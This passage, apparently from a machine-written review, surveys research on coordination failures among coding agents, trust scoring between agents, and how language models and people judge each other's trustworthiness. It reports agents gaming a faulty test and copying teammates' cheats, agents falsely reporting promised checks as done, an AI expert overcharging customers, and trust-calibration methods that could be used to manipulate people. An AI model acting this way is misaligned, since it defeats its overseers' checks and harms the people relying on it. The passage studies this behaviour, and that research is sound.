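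Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. On 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

In the version of the study for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models, when working together, still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Weak programming therefore does not explain the gap. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three out of ten.

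### What the pairs got wrong

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps messaging each other, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. They mostly used the messages to settle where each would work. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for the others. But in one failed task, the agents carefully divided up the lines of code and never discussed which parameter values their two features should use.

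Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | One agent announced where it would insert some code, and the other went on as if that code would not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it |
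| Poor communication | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

In the most common kind of failure, the agent had the information it needed to predict its partner but did not use it, as in the trust–agreement gap among negotiators.

Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training may contribute to this. Developers train models to require evidence before accepting a claim, which is sensible when users may try to mislead them. But an agent in CooperBench can't inspect its partner's copy of the code, so it has to take some reports on trust, and the broken promises show that those reports were not always reliable. The successful pairs partly got around the problem by making very specific commitments, such as naming the exact lines each would edit.

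### Does the gap remain with newer models?

In May 2026 the CooperBench (2026) project repeated the test with GPT-5.5. It also let the agents exchange code through Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, so both the model and the setup differed from the first study. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared similar arrangements on 47 of the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | One agent | Two equal partners | Two agents with more structure |
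|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% (26 of 47) | 28% (13 of 47) | 60% (28 of 47) |

The gap almost closed for GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.6 still succeeded half as often when it worked as two equal partners. The gains from structure over a single agent are small, and two extra successes out of 47 could easily be chance.

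For GPT-5.5, the added structure consisted mainly of a shared task list, a shared scratchpad and a lead agent that merged both features. On a sample of 50 tasks, the team succeeded in 31. Without the scratchpad, it succeeded in 15 of the 46 that finished, and without the task list, in 20 of 48. When agents worked as equal partners, neither was responsible for the merged result. In 32% of tasks they ended up with identical code, because each had copied the other's work and one feature had disappeared. When they failed, the merged code usually would not run. However, having a lead agent adds time. According to another CooperBench report, the team was faster than a single agent on only 37% of tasks.

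*Relic* also casts some doubt on the benchmark. Du and colleagues judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be broken and excluded them. On the remaining 469, the best published result was 59.1% for equal partners and 74.4% for a team with a lead agent. Faulty tasks may therefore explain many of the failures in the earlier figures, but they would not alone explain why pairs did worse than single agents on the same tasks.

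*The Specification Gap* (2026) found the same problem in a separate coding test. Splitting the work between agents lowered the score by about 32 percentage points for both Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap remained at every level of detail in the agents' instructions, but supplying the full instructions when the two halves were merged brought the score back to about 89%, the best a single agent achieved. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) traces such failures to a lack of any agent responsible for the interfaces, the points where one agent's code has to fit another's.

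A single result about teams of agents may be unreliable. *When Agents Coordinate* repeated its own experiments and found that, on the same task, teams of eight agents edited an average of 18 different files in one session and about four in the other. Results were much more stable when the task determined who did what. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) looked at 29 tasks that agents had already failed, so that they had experience to share before a second attempt. Agents succeeded 28% of the time with each of two methods of sharing it, and neither method was better than no coordination at helping them recover from a failure.

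### Rules that outlast the team

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the CooperBench researchers recommend training that rewards coordination, ways to check that agents have kept their commitments, and contract-like agreements. Du and colleagues tested something close to those checks and agreements. In their system, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes an interface. If the team adopts the rule, software enforces it even after every agent has been replaced.

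On ten larger software projects, teams of eight agents with this system fully met 19.8% of the requirements, compared with 14.1% for similar teams without it and 8.2% for a single agent. The teams with the system used about twice as many tokens as the single agent. So a team can be worth having when there is enough work to divide, though all of these success rates are low.

New agents passed 25.4% of tests on a new project when they inherited no rules, 34.6% when they inherited written rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced those rules. The gain from enforcement over written rules alone could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 point to nearly 16, but it fits the earlier finding that binding checks on an agent's actions did more than advice.

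### Trusting a teammate too much

Machines on a team need to check some of each other's work to keep errors from spreading, but they would get little done if they checked everything. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures among agents that were estimating probabilities together. In one, later agents did not notice that an earlier agent had supplied no real evidence, and they settled on a confident estimate. In the other, a correct minority view disappeared under criticism from the group.

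"How much do these agents trust each other?" is too vague a question for someone designing a team. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, adopt three more precise measures from earlier work by Qi and colleagues:

- strength is how readily an agent accepts another's claims;
- scope is what that acceptance authorises;
- revocability is how quickly someone can withdraw the permission.

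Suppose a fault makes the backup agent send one false report an hour. The file assistant accepts 90% of reports without checking, and each false report it accepts leads it to delete records worth 40. If it takes ten hours to withdraw the assistant's permission to delete, the expected loss is 0.9 × 40 × 10 = 360. Halving its trust, so that it accepts only 45% of reports without checking, would reduce the loss to 180, but the assistant would also have to check many more accurate reports. Withdrawing the permission after one hour, or limiting each deletion to records worth no more than 4, would cut the loss to 36 without slowing ordinary work.

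Qi and colleagues found that more trust between agents made them more successful at tasks, but also more likely to disclose more than they should and act beyond their authority. Both happen because an agent that trusts its peers accepts their reports without checking them, whether the reports are useful or harmful. Agents may also accept from other agents what they would refuse from a user.

Nipu and colleagues propose tying permissions to several separate scores, including one for whether an agent's claims are accurate and one for whether it behaves cooperatively. A low score for accuracy reduces the others. If an agent scores 0.95 for behaviour but only 0.2 for accuracy, and the link between the two has a strength of 0.9, its effective score for behaviour is

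0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2)) = 0.27.

An agent that is always agreeable but often wrong would lose its more dangerous permissions. The system recalculates the scores after every step, so it can withdraw a permission within a few interactions.

Each failure also counts more than a success. If failures are weighted three times as heavily, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. The score is deliberately lower than the agent's actual reliability, which could deny a reliable agent work that it would do well. The design also assumes that some check can detect when an agent's claims become unreliable, which is often the hardest part. Nipu and colleagues tested the design only in a numerical simulation, without language models.

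### Cheating that spreads

Agents learn from their teammates' work what is possible and what seems to be allowed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to test whether cheating spreads this way. The experiments were preregistered, meaning their designs and predictions were fixed in advance, and involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

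The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, 4 of 68 (6%) cheated.

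Seeing a cheat succeed had a much larger effect. These results, also for GPT-5.6 Luna, come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
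| An unmarked cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the mark of acceptance as permission, and they often mentioned it in their written reasoning. A teammate's cheat also gives them a method that works when every honest attempt has failed. Changing only the label changed how many agents copied the same code, but permission can't be the whole explanation if agents also copied cheats that had been rejected.

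The habit of cheating partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheat and 64 planted honest agents, and nothing was marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

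Models also differed greatly. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. That ranking may not hold in other experiments. Vaid cites one by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

All the tasks were programming problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates could be much lower in ordinary work. Even so, a model's behaviour alone was a poor predictor of its behaviour in a team, which weakens any safety test that examines one agent at a time.

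Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before a cheat is accepted, because warnings help much less afterwards. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested that.

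## How does trust form between machines and people?

Agents depend on people as well as on other agents. Before deleting an old database, the file assistant can ask the owner, but the answer is useful only if the owner knows what the database contains. Let c be the probability that the owner recognises an important database. In the earlier example, the freed storage was worth 10, there was a 1% chance of losing records worth 5,000, and interrupting the owner cost 1. Asking first then has an expected value of

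10 × (1 − 0.01c) − 0.01 × (1 − c) × 5,000 − 1 = 49.9c − 41.

This is better than leaving the database alone if c is above 0.82, and better than making a backup if c is above 0.93. To choose between the three options, the assistant needs an estimate of the owner's competence.

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) uses a standard division of trustworthiness into competence, benevolence and integrity. Competence is having the skills that the task requires. Benevolence is wanting to benefit the trustor, not just oneself. Competence is not enough without benevolence, because a departing employee may know exactly what a database contains and want to destroy it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trustor shares. An owner who promises to check every request and then approves them all unread may be competent and well-meaning but lacks integrity.

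### Artificial trust in robotics

Roboticists call a robot's estimate of how likely a teammate is to succeed at a task "artificial trust". *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) uses it to divide work between people and robots. The method learns what each teammate can do and gives each task to the one with the highest expected reward, which depends on trust in the teammate, the value of the task, and the cost of using that teammate.

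In the simplest version, the expected reward is trust × value − cost. Suppose a task is worth 10. A person who succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 4 has an expected reward of 9 − 4 = 5. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time at a cost of 1 has an expected reward of 7 − 1 = 6, so it gets the task even though it is less reliable.

A robot may also need to decide whether to believe what a person tells it. *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) presents a robot that estimates how trustworthy its informants are. The robot uses a form of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, which could help it tell a mistaken informant from one who is trying to mislead it.

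*Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) pointed out that most research had considered only people's trust in machines. It proposed a model that tracks trust in both directions as the work proceeds, so the robot can act on both estimates. For example, a robot handing over a heavy part could slow down if it had little trust in the person's grip, or if the person seemed nervous about the robot.

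### How language models judge people

Lerman and Dover tested how language models judge a person from a written description. In five scenarios, the model rated a senior manager or chose how much to lend, how much to donate, how many days to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions signalled high or low competence, benevolence and integrity, and differed in the person's age, gender and religion. They ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5, and gave the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

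The models responded more strongly to the three qualities than people did. In the manager scenario, changing a quality from low to high raised the models' scores by 3.2 to 3.6 points on average and people's by 1.3 to 1.6. In the babysitter scenario, the correlation between competence and trust was 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for people. The three qualities explained almost none of the variation in the donation amounts people chose.

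People also showed a strong halo effect, in which someone who seems competent also seems kinder and more honest. The models judged the three qualities more separately. That could be an advantage, since an owner who knows a lot about databases is not necessarily honest. Benevolence usually affected the models' trust more than people's, which could make the models easier to influence with kind words.

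The models were more consistent than the people partly because of the study's design. Lerman and Dover ran each model many times on each description, whereas the 1,000 people differed in temperament and experience. One person who answered the same question repeatedly might look consistent too.

The models showed stronger and more consistent biases than people did. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. They also lent about $2,000 to $14,000 more to an applicant described as Jewish than to one described as Christian, and one model donated up to $1,700 more to a recipient aged 60 than to one aged 20. The models showed little bias in the babysitter scenario and, with one exception, in the manager scenario, so a test in one setting would not have revealed the biases in another.

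The study identifies what changes a model's trust, but it can't measure whether that trust is calibrated, because the people in the descriptions were fictional and nobody can know how much trust they deserved.

### What training teaches a model to expect

A model may predict that people will behave well or badly even without information about a particular person. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested where such predictions come from. They wrote sets of synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants, keeping the tasks and settings the same across sets but varying the users' motives. Most users wanted to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit them in the antisocial set. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the open model Qwen3-32B on each set.

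The copies played the investor in a trust game and could send up to $10. Before choosing, they sometimes saw a record of the other player's earlier exchanges. The table gives the average amount sent after ten such exchanges. In the last column, a random device set the amount returned, but the other player still kept the rest.

| Record and model | To a person | To an AI-assistant user | When a device decides |
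|---|---|---|---|
| Generous record, prosocial model | $8.60 | $8.60 | $8.90 |
| Generous record, antisocial model | $7.30 | $3.70 | $9.00 |
| Exploitative record, prosocial model | $4.30 | – | $5.40 |
| Exploitative record, antisocial model | $0.08 | – | $7.19 |

The antisocial model's distrust was directed at people, especially users of AI assistants, whom its training had described. Given the same evidence about each, it sent a device most of its money and a person almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues report results for AI agents as partners only in cases without a record. The prosocial model predicted higher returns from these agents than the antisocial model did, but the amounts the two models sent differed less than they did with people.

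The two models could have different expectations without either reasoning badly. Under the beta formula, a trustor that starts as if it had seen eight good dealings and two bad ones estimates p at 0.8, and one that starts with the reverse estimates it at 0.2. After ten more dealings, all bad, the estimates fall to 0.4 and 0.1, so some difference should remain. But the prosocial model sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges and $4.30 after ten, though more evidence of bad conduct should not have increased its trust.

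The models' forecasts also did not determine their choices. Both models expected an AI-assistant user with a generous record to return about $15 if sent the full $10, yet the antisocial model sent less than half as much as the prosocial one. Similarly, the negotiators who identified a saboteur still voted badly. The amount sent is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a model may send money out of generosity.

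The antisocial training also made the model suspicious of ordinary requests. It attributed bad intentions to the user in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. For requests that could serve good or bad purposes, the figure was 99%, and it was no lower after five earlier requests that suggested the user meant well. Despite this suspicion, the model gave considerably more help with malicious requests than the original model did, and slightly less with harmless ones.

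In a further test, five agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons, so if each agent caught 10 tons, 50 would remain and the lake would recover completely. Five agents running on the original model kept the lake stocked for all 12 months. When an antisocial agent replaced one of them, all 15 groups failed, after 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons in the first month and later exceeded its promised limit 82% of the time. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year.

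To check whether the model had simply learned to imitate badly behaved assistants, Kumar and colleagues removed descriptions of assistants' behaviour from the antisocial texts. The low trust and the failures at the lake remained. Even when antisocial texts made up only 1% of the training data, the model endorsed the antisocial view of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% without them.

Only some of the results carried over to a second model, OLMo. The broader finding did, since OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. After an exploitative record, OLMo's antisocial version also sent more when a device decided than when a person did ($3.50 against $1.50). But its prosocial version sent even more when a device decided ($6.50), whereas with Qwen the antisocial version had sent more.

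### How much models expect others to return

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured how trustworthy 20 models already expected others to be. They showed each model five invented exchanges from a trust game and asked what fraction of the money the trustee would return next time. They then generated five new exchanges, using the model's answer as the average return, and asked again. They repeated this process 30 times without letting the model see earlier rounds.

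Each round pulls the answer towards what the model expected all along. The five trustees receive $75 in total. If the model behaves like a Bayesian with an initial expectation worth α returned dollars and β kept ones, its answer after seeing an average return of r is

(α + 75r) / (α + β + 75).

People in earlier experiments returned 37.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, which corresponds to α + β of about 17. With those values, a chain that starts at 90% moves to 80%, then 72%, and continues towards 37%. Each round multiplies the influence of the starting point by 75/92, so less than 2% of it remains after 20 rounds.

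GPT-4.1's expectations were the closest to human behaviour, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were lower. Some older models' answers clustered around two values. The difference matters to an investor because the experimenter triples the investment, so the investor gains only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the trustee, because a model that can forecast what others will return is not necessarily trustworthy itself. Its expectations of others predicted its own returns with a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for average human behaviour and 0.161 for the assumption that every return was equally likely. This suggests that GPT-4.1 treats others roughly as it expects people to treat one another, but its expectations were only slightly more accurate than the human average as a predictor, and the published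 comparison covers only that model.

They then varied the description of the investor. GPT-4.1 predicted that the trustee would return 18% to an investor described as neither warm nor competent, 20% to one who was only competent, 35% to one who was only warm, and 45% to one who was both. At these predicted rates, an investor who wasn't warm would lose money even if they were competent.

*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* objects that trust games reduce trust to a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs. An assistant deciding whether to believe its owner also has to consider what the owner said, what the task requires and what would happen if the answer were wrong.

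### Do people trust machines too little or too much?

Lee and See describe two mistakes people can make with machines: relying on one that doesn't deserve trust, and refusing to rely on one that does. Low trust in an experiment is therefore not necessarily a problem, because the machine may not deserve more.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,552 people for *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Of these, 2,905 played five games for money, and the other 647 tried to identify which decisions came from ChatGPT. In the games, ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of one of the players, who still received the winnings, so treating ChatGPT badly cost another person money.

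| Decision | When a person decided for the partner | When ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a game where cooperating pays if both do it | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

Participants returned less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. Tailoring ChatGPT's decisions to the other player's personality did not help. But when participants did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to let ChatGPT decide. Players let ChatGPT decide in 41% of cases when nobody could see it and in 38% when their partner could.

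Whether participants were wrong to trust ChatGPT less depends on how it played. The people who judged its decisions had difficulty telling them from human ones unless they also saw written justifications. This suggests that ChatGPT did not behave conspicuously worse than people, but it is only indirect evidence that participants trusted it too little.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) provides a clearer test because the AI's conduct is known. Participants acted as customers who could not judge an expert's work, as often happens with car repairs. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it was worth 10. A cheap treatment solved only small problems, while an expensive one solved both. Customers who chose not to go to an expert kept 1.6. Without rules, an expert could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

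About 66% of customers approached a human expert, but only 44–50% approached an AI expert. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model instructed to maximise its owner's profit. It always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Most human experts were honest, although about 30% intended to cheat at least one of their four customers.

Customers were therefore right to trust the AI less, but many still trusted it too much. Even the version with the lowest price charged 5 for a treatment that worked half the time, so customers could expect an average of 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0, compared with 1.6 for staying away. The versions that had seen data from earlier markets charged 7, so their customers could expect to lose 2 on average.

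When a liability rule forced experts to solve the problem, the gap disappeared, and 77–78% of customers approached either kind of expert. Customers no longer had to predict whether the expert would treat them properly.

### Competence, warmth and a human manner

To trust machines the right amount, people have to respond to the right signs. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show different levels of warmth and competence. In this part of the study, 58 people each had 18 exchanges with it and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Raising competence from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

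Most of the effect of competence came from the difference between the lowest and middle levels, so participants may mainly have been rejecting a plainly incompetent chatbot. Participants were mostly young, with an average age of about 21 across the whole study. The ratings measure how competence affected trust, not whether people could recognise a competent answer that was wrong.

GPT-4.1 gave the opposite weight to the two qualities when it predicted returns in the trust game, probably because the tasks differ. Returning money takes no skill, so what matters is whether the other party is willing, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about biology mostly needs to know whether it can answer. In one experiment that *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reviews, signs of both ability and benevolence predicted whether people complied with an AI teammate's requests, while signs of integrity were less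 informative.

A chatbot can seem human without seeming more capable. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested how humanlike design affects trust among 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response times, used informal language and tried to build a relationship. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and a factual tone.

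People rated the humanlike version of the chatbot about 0.4 points more human on a five-point scale, and they sent it more messages. But being humanlike didn't change how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed, or how many points people entrusted to it in a trust game. The researchers could rule out all but a small average effect on trust.

The effects appeared to differ between countries. Some humanlike features raised Brazilian participants' stated trust in AI, while one combination of features lowered Japanese participants' stated trust. These comparisons were exploratory and involved only about 100 people per version in each country. The conversations were also short and covered everyday subjects such as food. A warm manner might matter more to someone seeking advice about an illness or a debt.

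### Do explanations improve calibration?

An explanation can make people trust a machine more without helping them notice its mistakes. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to record how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. For example, suppose an assistant's advice is right 80% of the time, and two kinds of explanation have these effects:

| Explanation | Follow good advice | Follow bad advice | Follow advice overall |
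|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Fluent but uninformative | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Reveals errors | 85% | 25% | 73% |

People who saw the fluent explanation were no better at telling good advice from bad, because their acceptance of both rose by 20 points. Only the last kind of explanation improved calibration, though people surveyed about trust would probably favour the fluent one.

According to *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, work on explainable AI has largely tried to promote trust by giving reasons that make the system seem more competent. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed. Although this does not directly measure whether trust was calibrated, it suggests that researchers should not judge such information by how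 much people like it.

The same paper cites a study by Gajos and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's advice. These can reduce over-reliance, but calibration also requires people to accept good advice, and those who become more cautious may start to reject it. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people often continue to trust someone after seeing them violate that trust, so even clear evidence of unreliability may not be enough to correct over-reliance.

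Better evidence comes from a further experiment by Erlei, in which some customers could see an AI expert's objective. Human experts could hand their decisions to the AI. In one version, the AI always maximised the expert's profit, and in the other, the expert chose its objective, which could include the customer's interests. The figures below are for markets with no rules.

| AI's objective | Hidden: customers who approached an expert | Shown: customers who approached an expert | Hidden: average earnings | Shown: average earnings |
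|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the expert's profit | 70% | 56% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Chosen by the expert | 66% | 80% | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Disclosure lowered trust when the AI served only the expert and raised it when better objectives were available. Customers earned more in both cases, so their trust had become better calibrated. When experts could choose the AI's objective, disclosure led 58% of customers to choose an expert whose AI maximised the two sides' combined earnings, up from 20% without it. The share who chose an expert whose AI served only the expert fell from 53% to 11%.

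The information was useful because it was true and because AIs with different objectives behaved differently. Outside the experiment, a company could publish one objective and give its AI another, and Erlei suggests that regulation may be needed to make such statements credible. An AI's own account of its objective would be even weaker evidence, since models are poor at predicting their general tendencies.

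Even a true objective can leave out something that matters to the customer. In simulations under the liability rule, the AI that maximised combined earnings overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging moves money from the customer to the expert without changing the total, so the AI's instructions allowed it.

### Previews of an action

Before approving a deletion, an owner could ask for a preview of its consequences, such as a list of the programs that read the files. This is more specific than an objective, but its value depends on how often it reveals harm. Suppose 5% of proposed deletions are harmful, and the preview shows a problem in 60% of those and in none of the safe ones. After a preview that shows no problem, the probability of harm is

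(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) = 2.1%.

The risk has fallen by more than half. But if the preview reveals only 10% of the harmful cases, the remaining risk is 4.5%, and the owner has learned almost nothing. That could easily happen when the same model proposes the action and writes the preview, because one mistake can affect both, as it probably would have with PocketOS's agent.

An owner who takes a preview that shows no problems as proof of safety would therefore approve too much, like the agent that filed the compliance report in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The customers in Erlei's study saw an objective rather than a forecast, so the results do not show whether people would allow for errors in a preview.

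### Robots that adjust people's trust

A robot can try to calibrate people's trust in it rather than leave them to do so themselves. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes two steps towards this. The first, a system called OPTIMo, estimates a person's trust as the work proceeds, using Bayesian updating and the robot's performance on the task. The second, trust-POMDP, includes such an estimate in the robot's decisions. A POMDP is a method for choosing actions when part of the state is hidden, in this case how much the person trusts the robot. The robot can then act to raise trust when the person relies on it too little and lower it when they rely on it too much.

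For example, if a person seems nervous, a robot clearing a table might start with a plastic bottle and leave the wine glasses until the person has seen it succeed. If the person has stopped watching, the robot might ask for confirmation before touching the glasses.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes a similar loop for teams that search dangerous places. The robot would estimate trust from people's behaviour and adapt its own behaviour in response. It would aim for enough trust for the task rather than as much as possible, because the amount a team needs changes with the situation. The robot would also give up some autonomy when a decision requires a value judgement, so that a person takes responsibility for the decision.

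These methods can calibrate trust only if the robot's estimate of its own reliability is accurate. A robot that has not detected that its camera is dirty would misread a person's justified hesitation as too little trust and try to reassure them. The robot's owner may also want people to trust it more than they should, and the same methods would work just as well for that.
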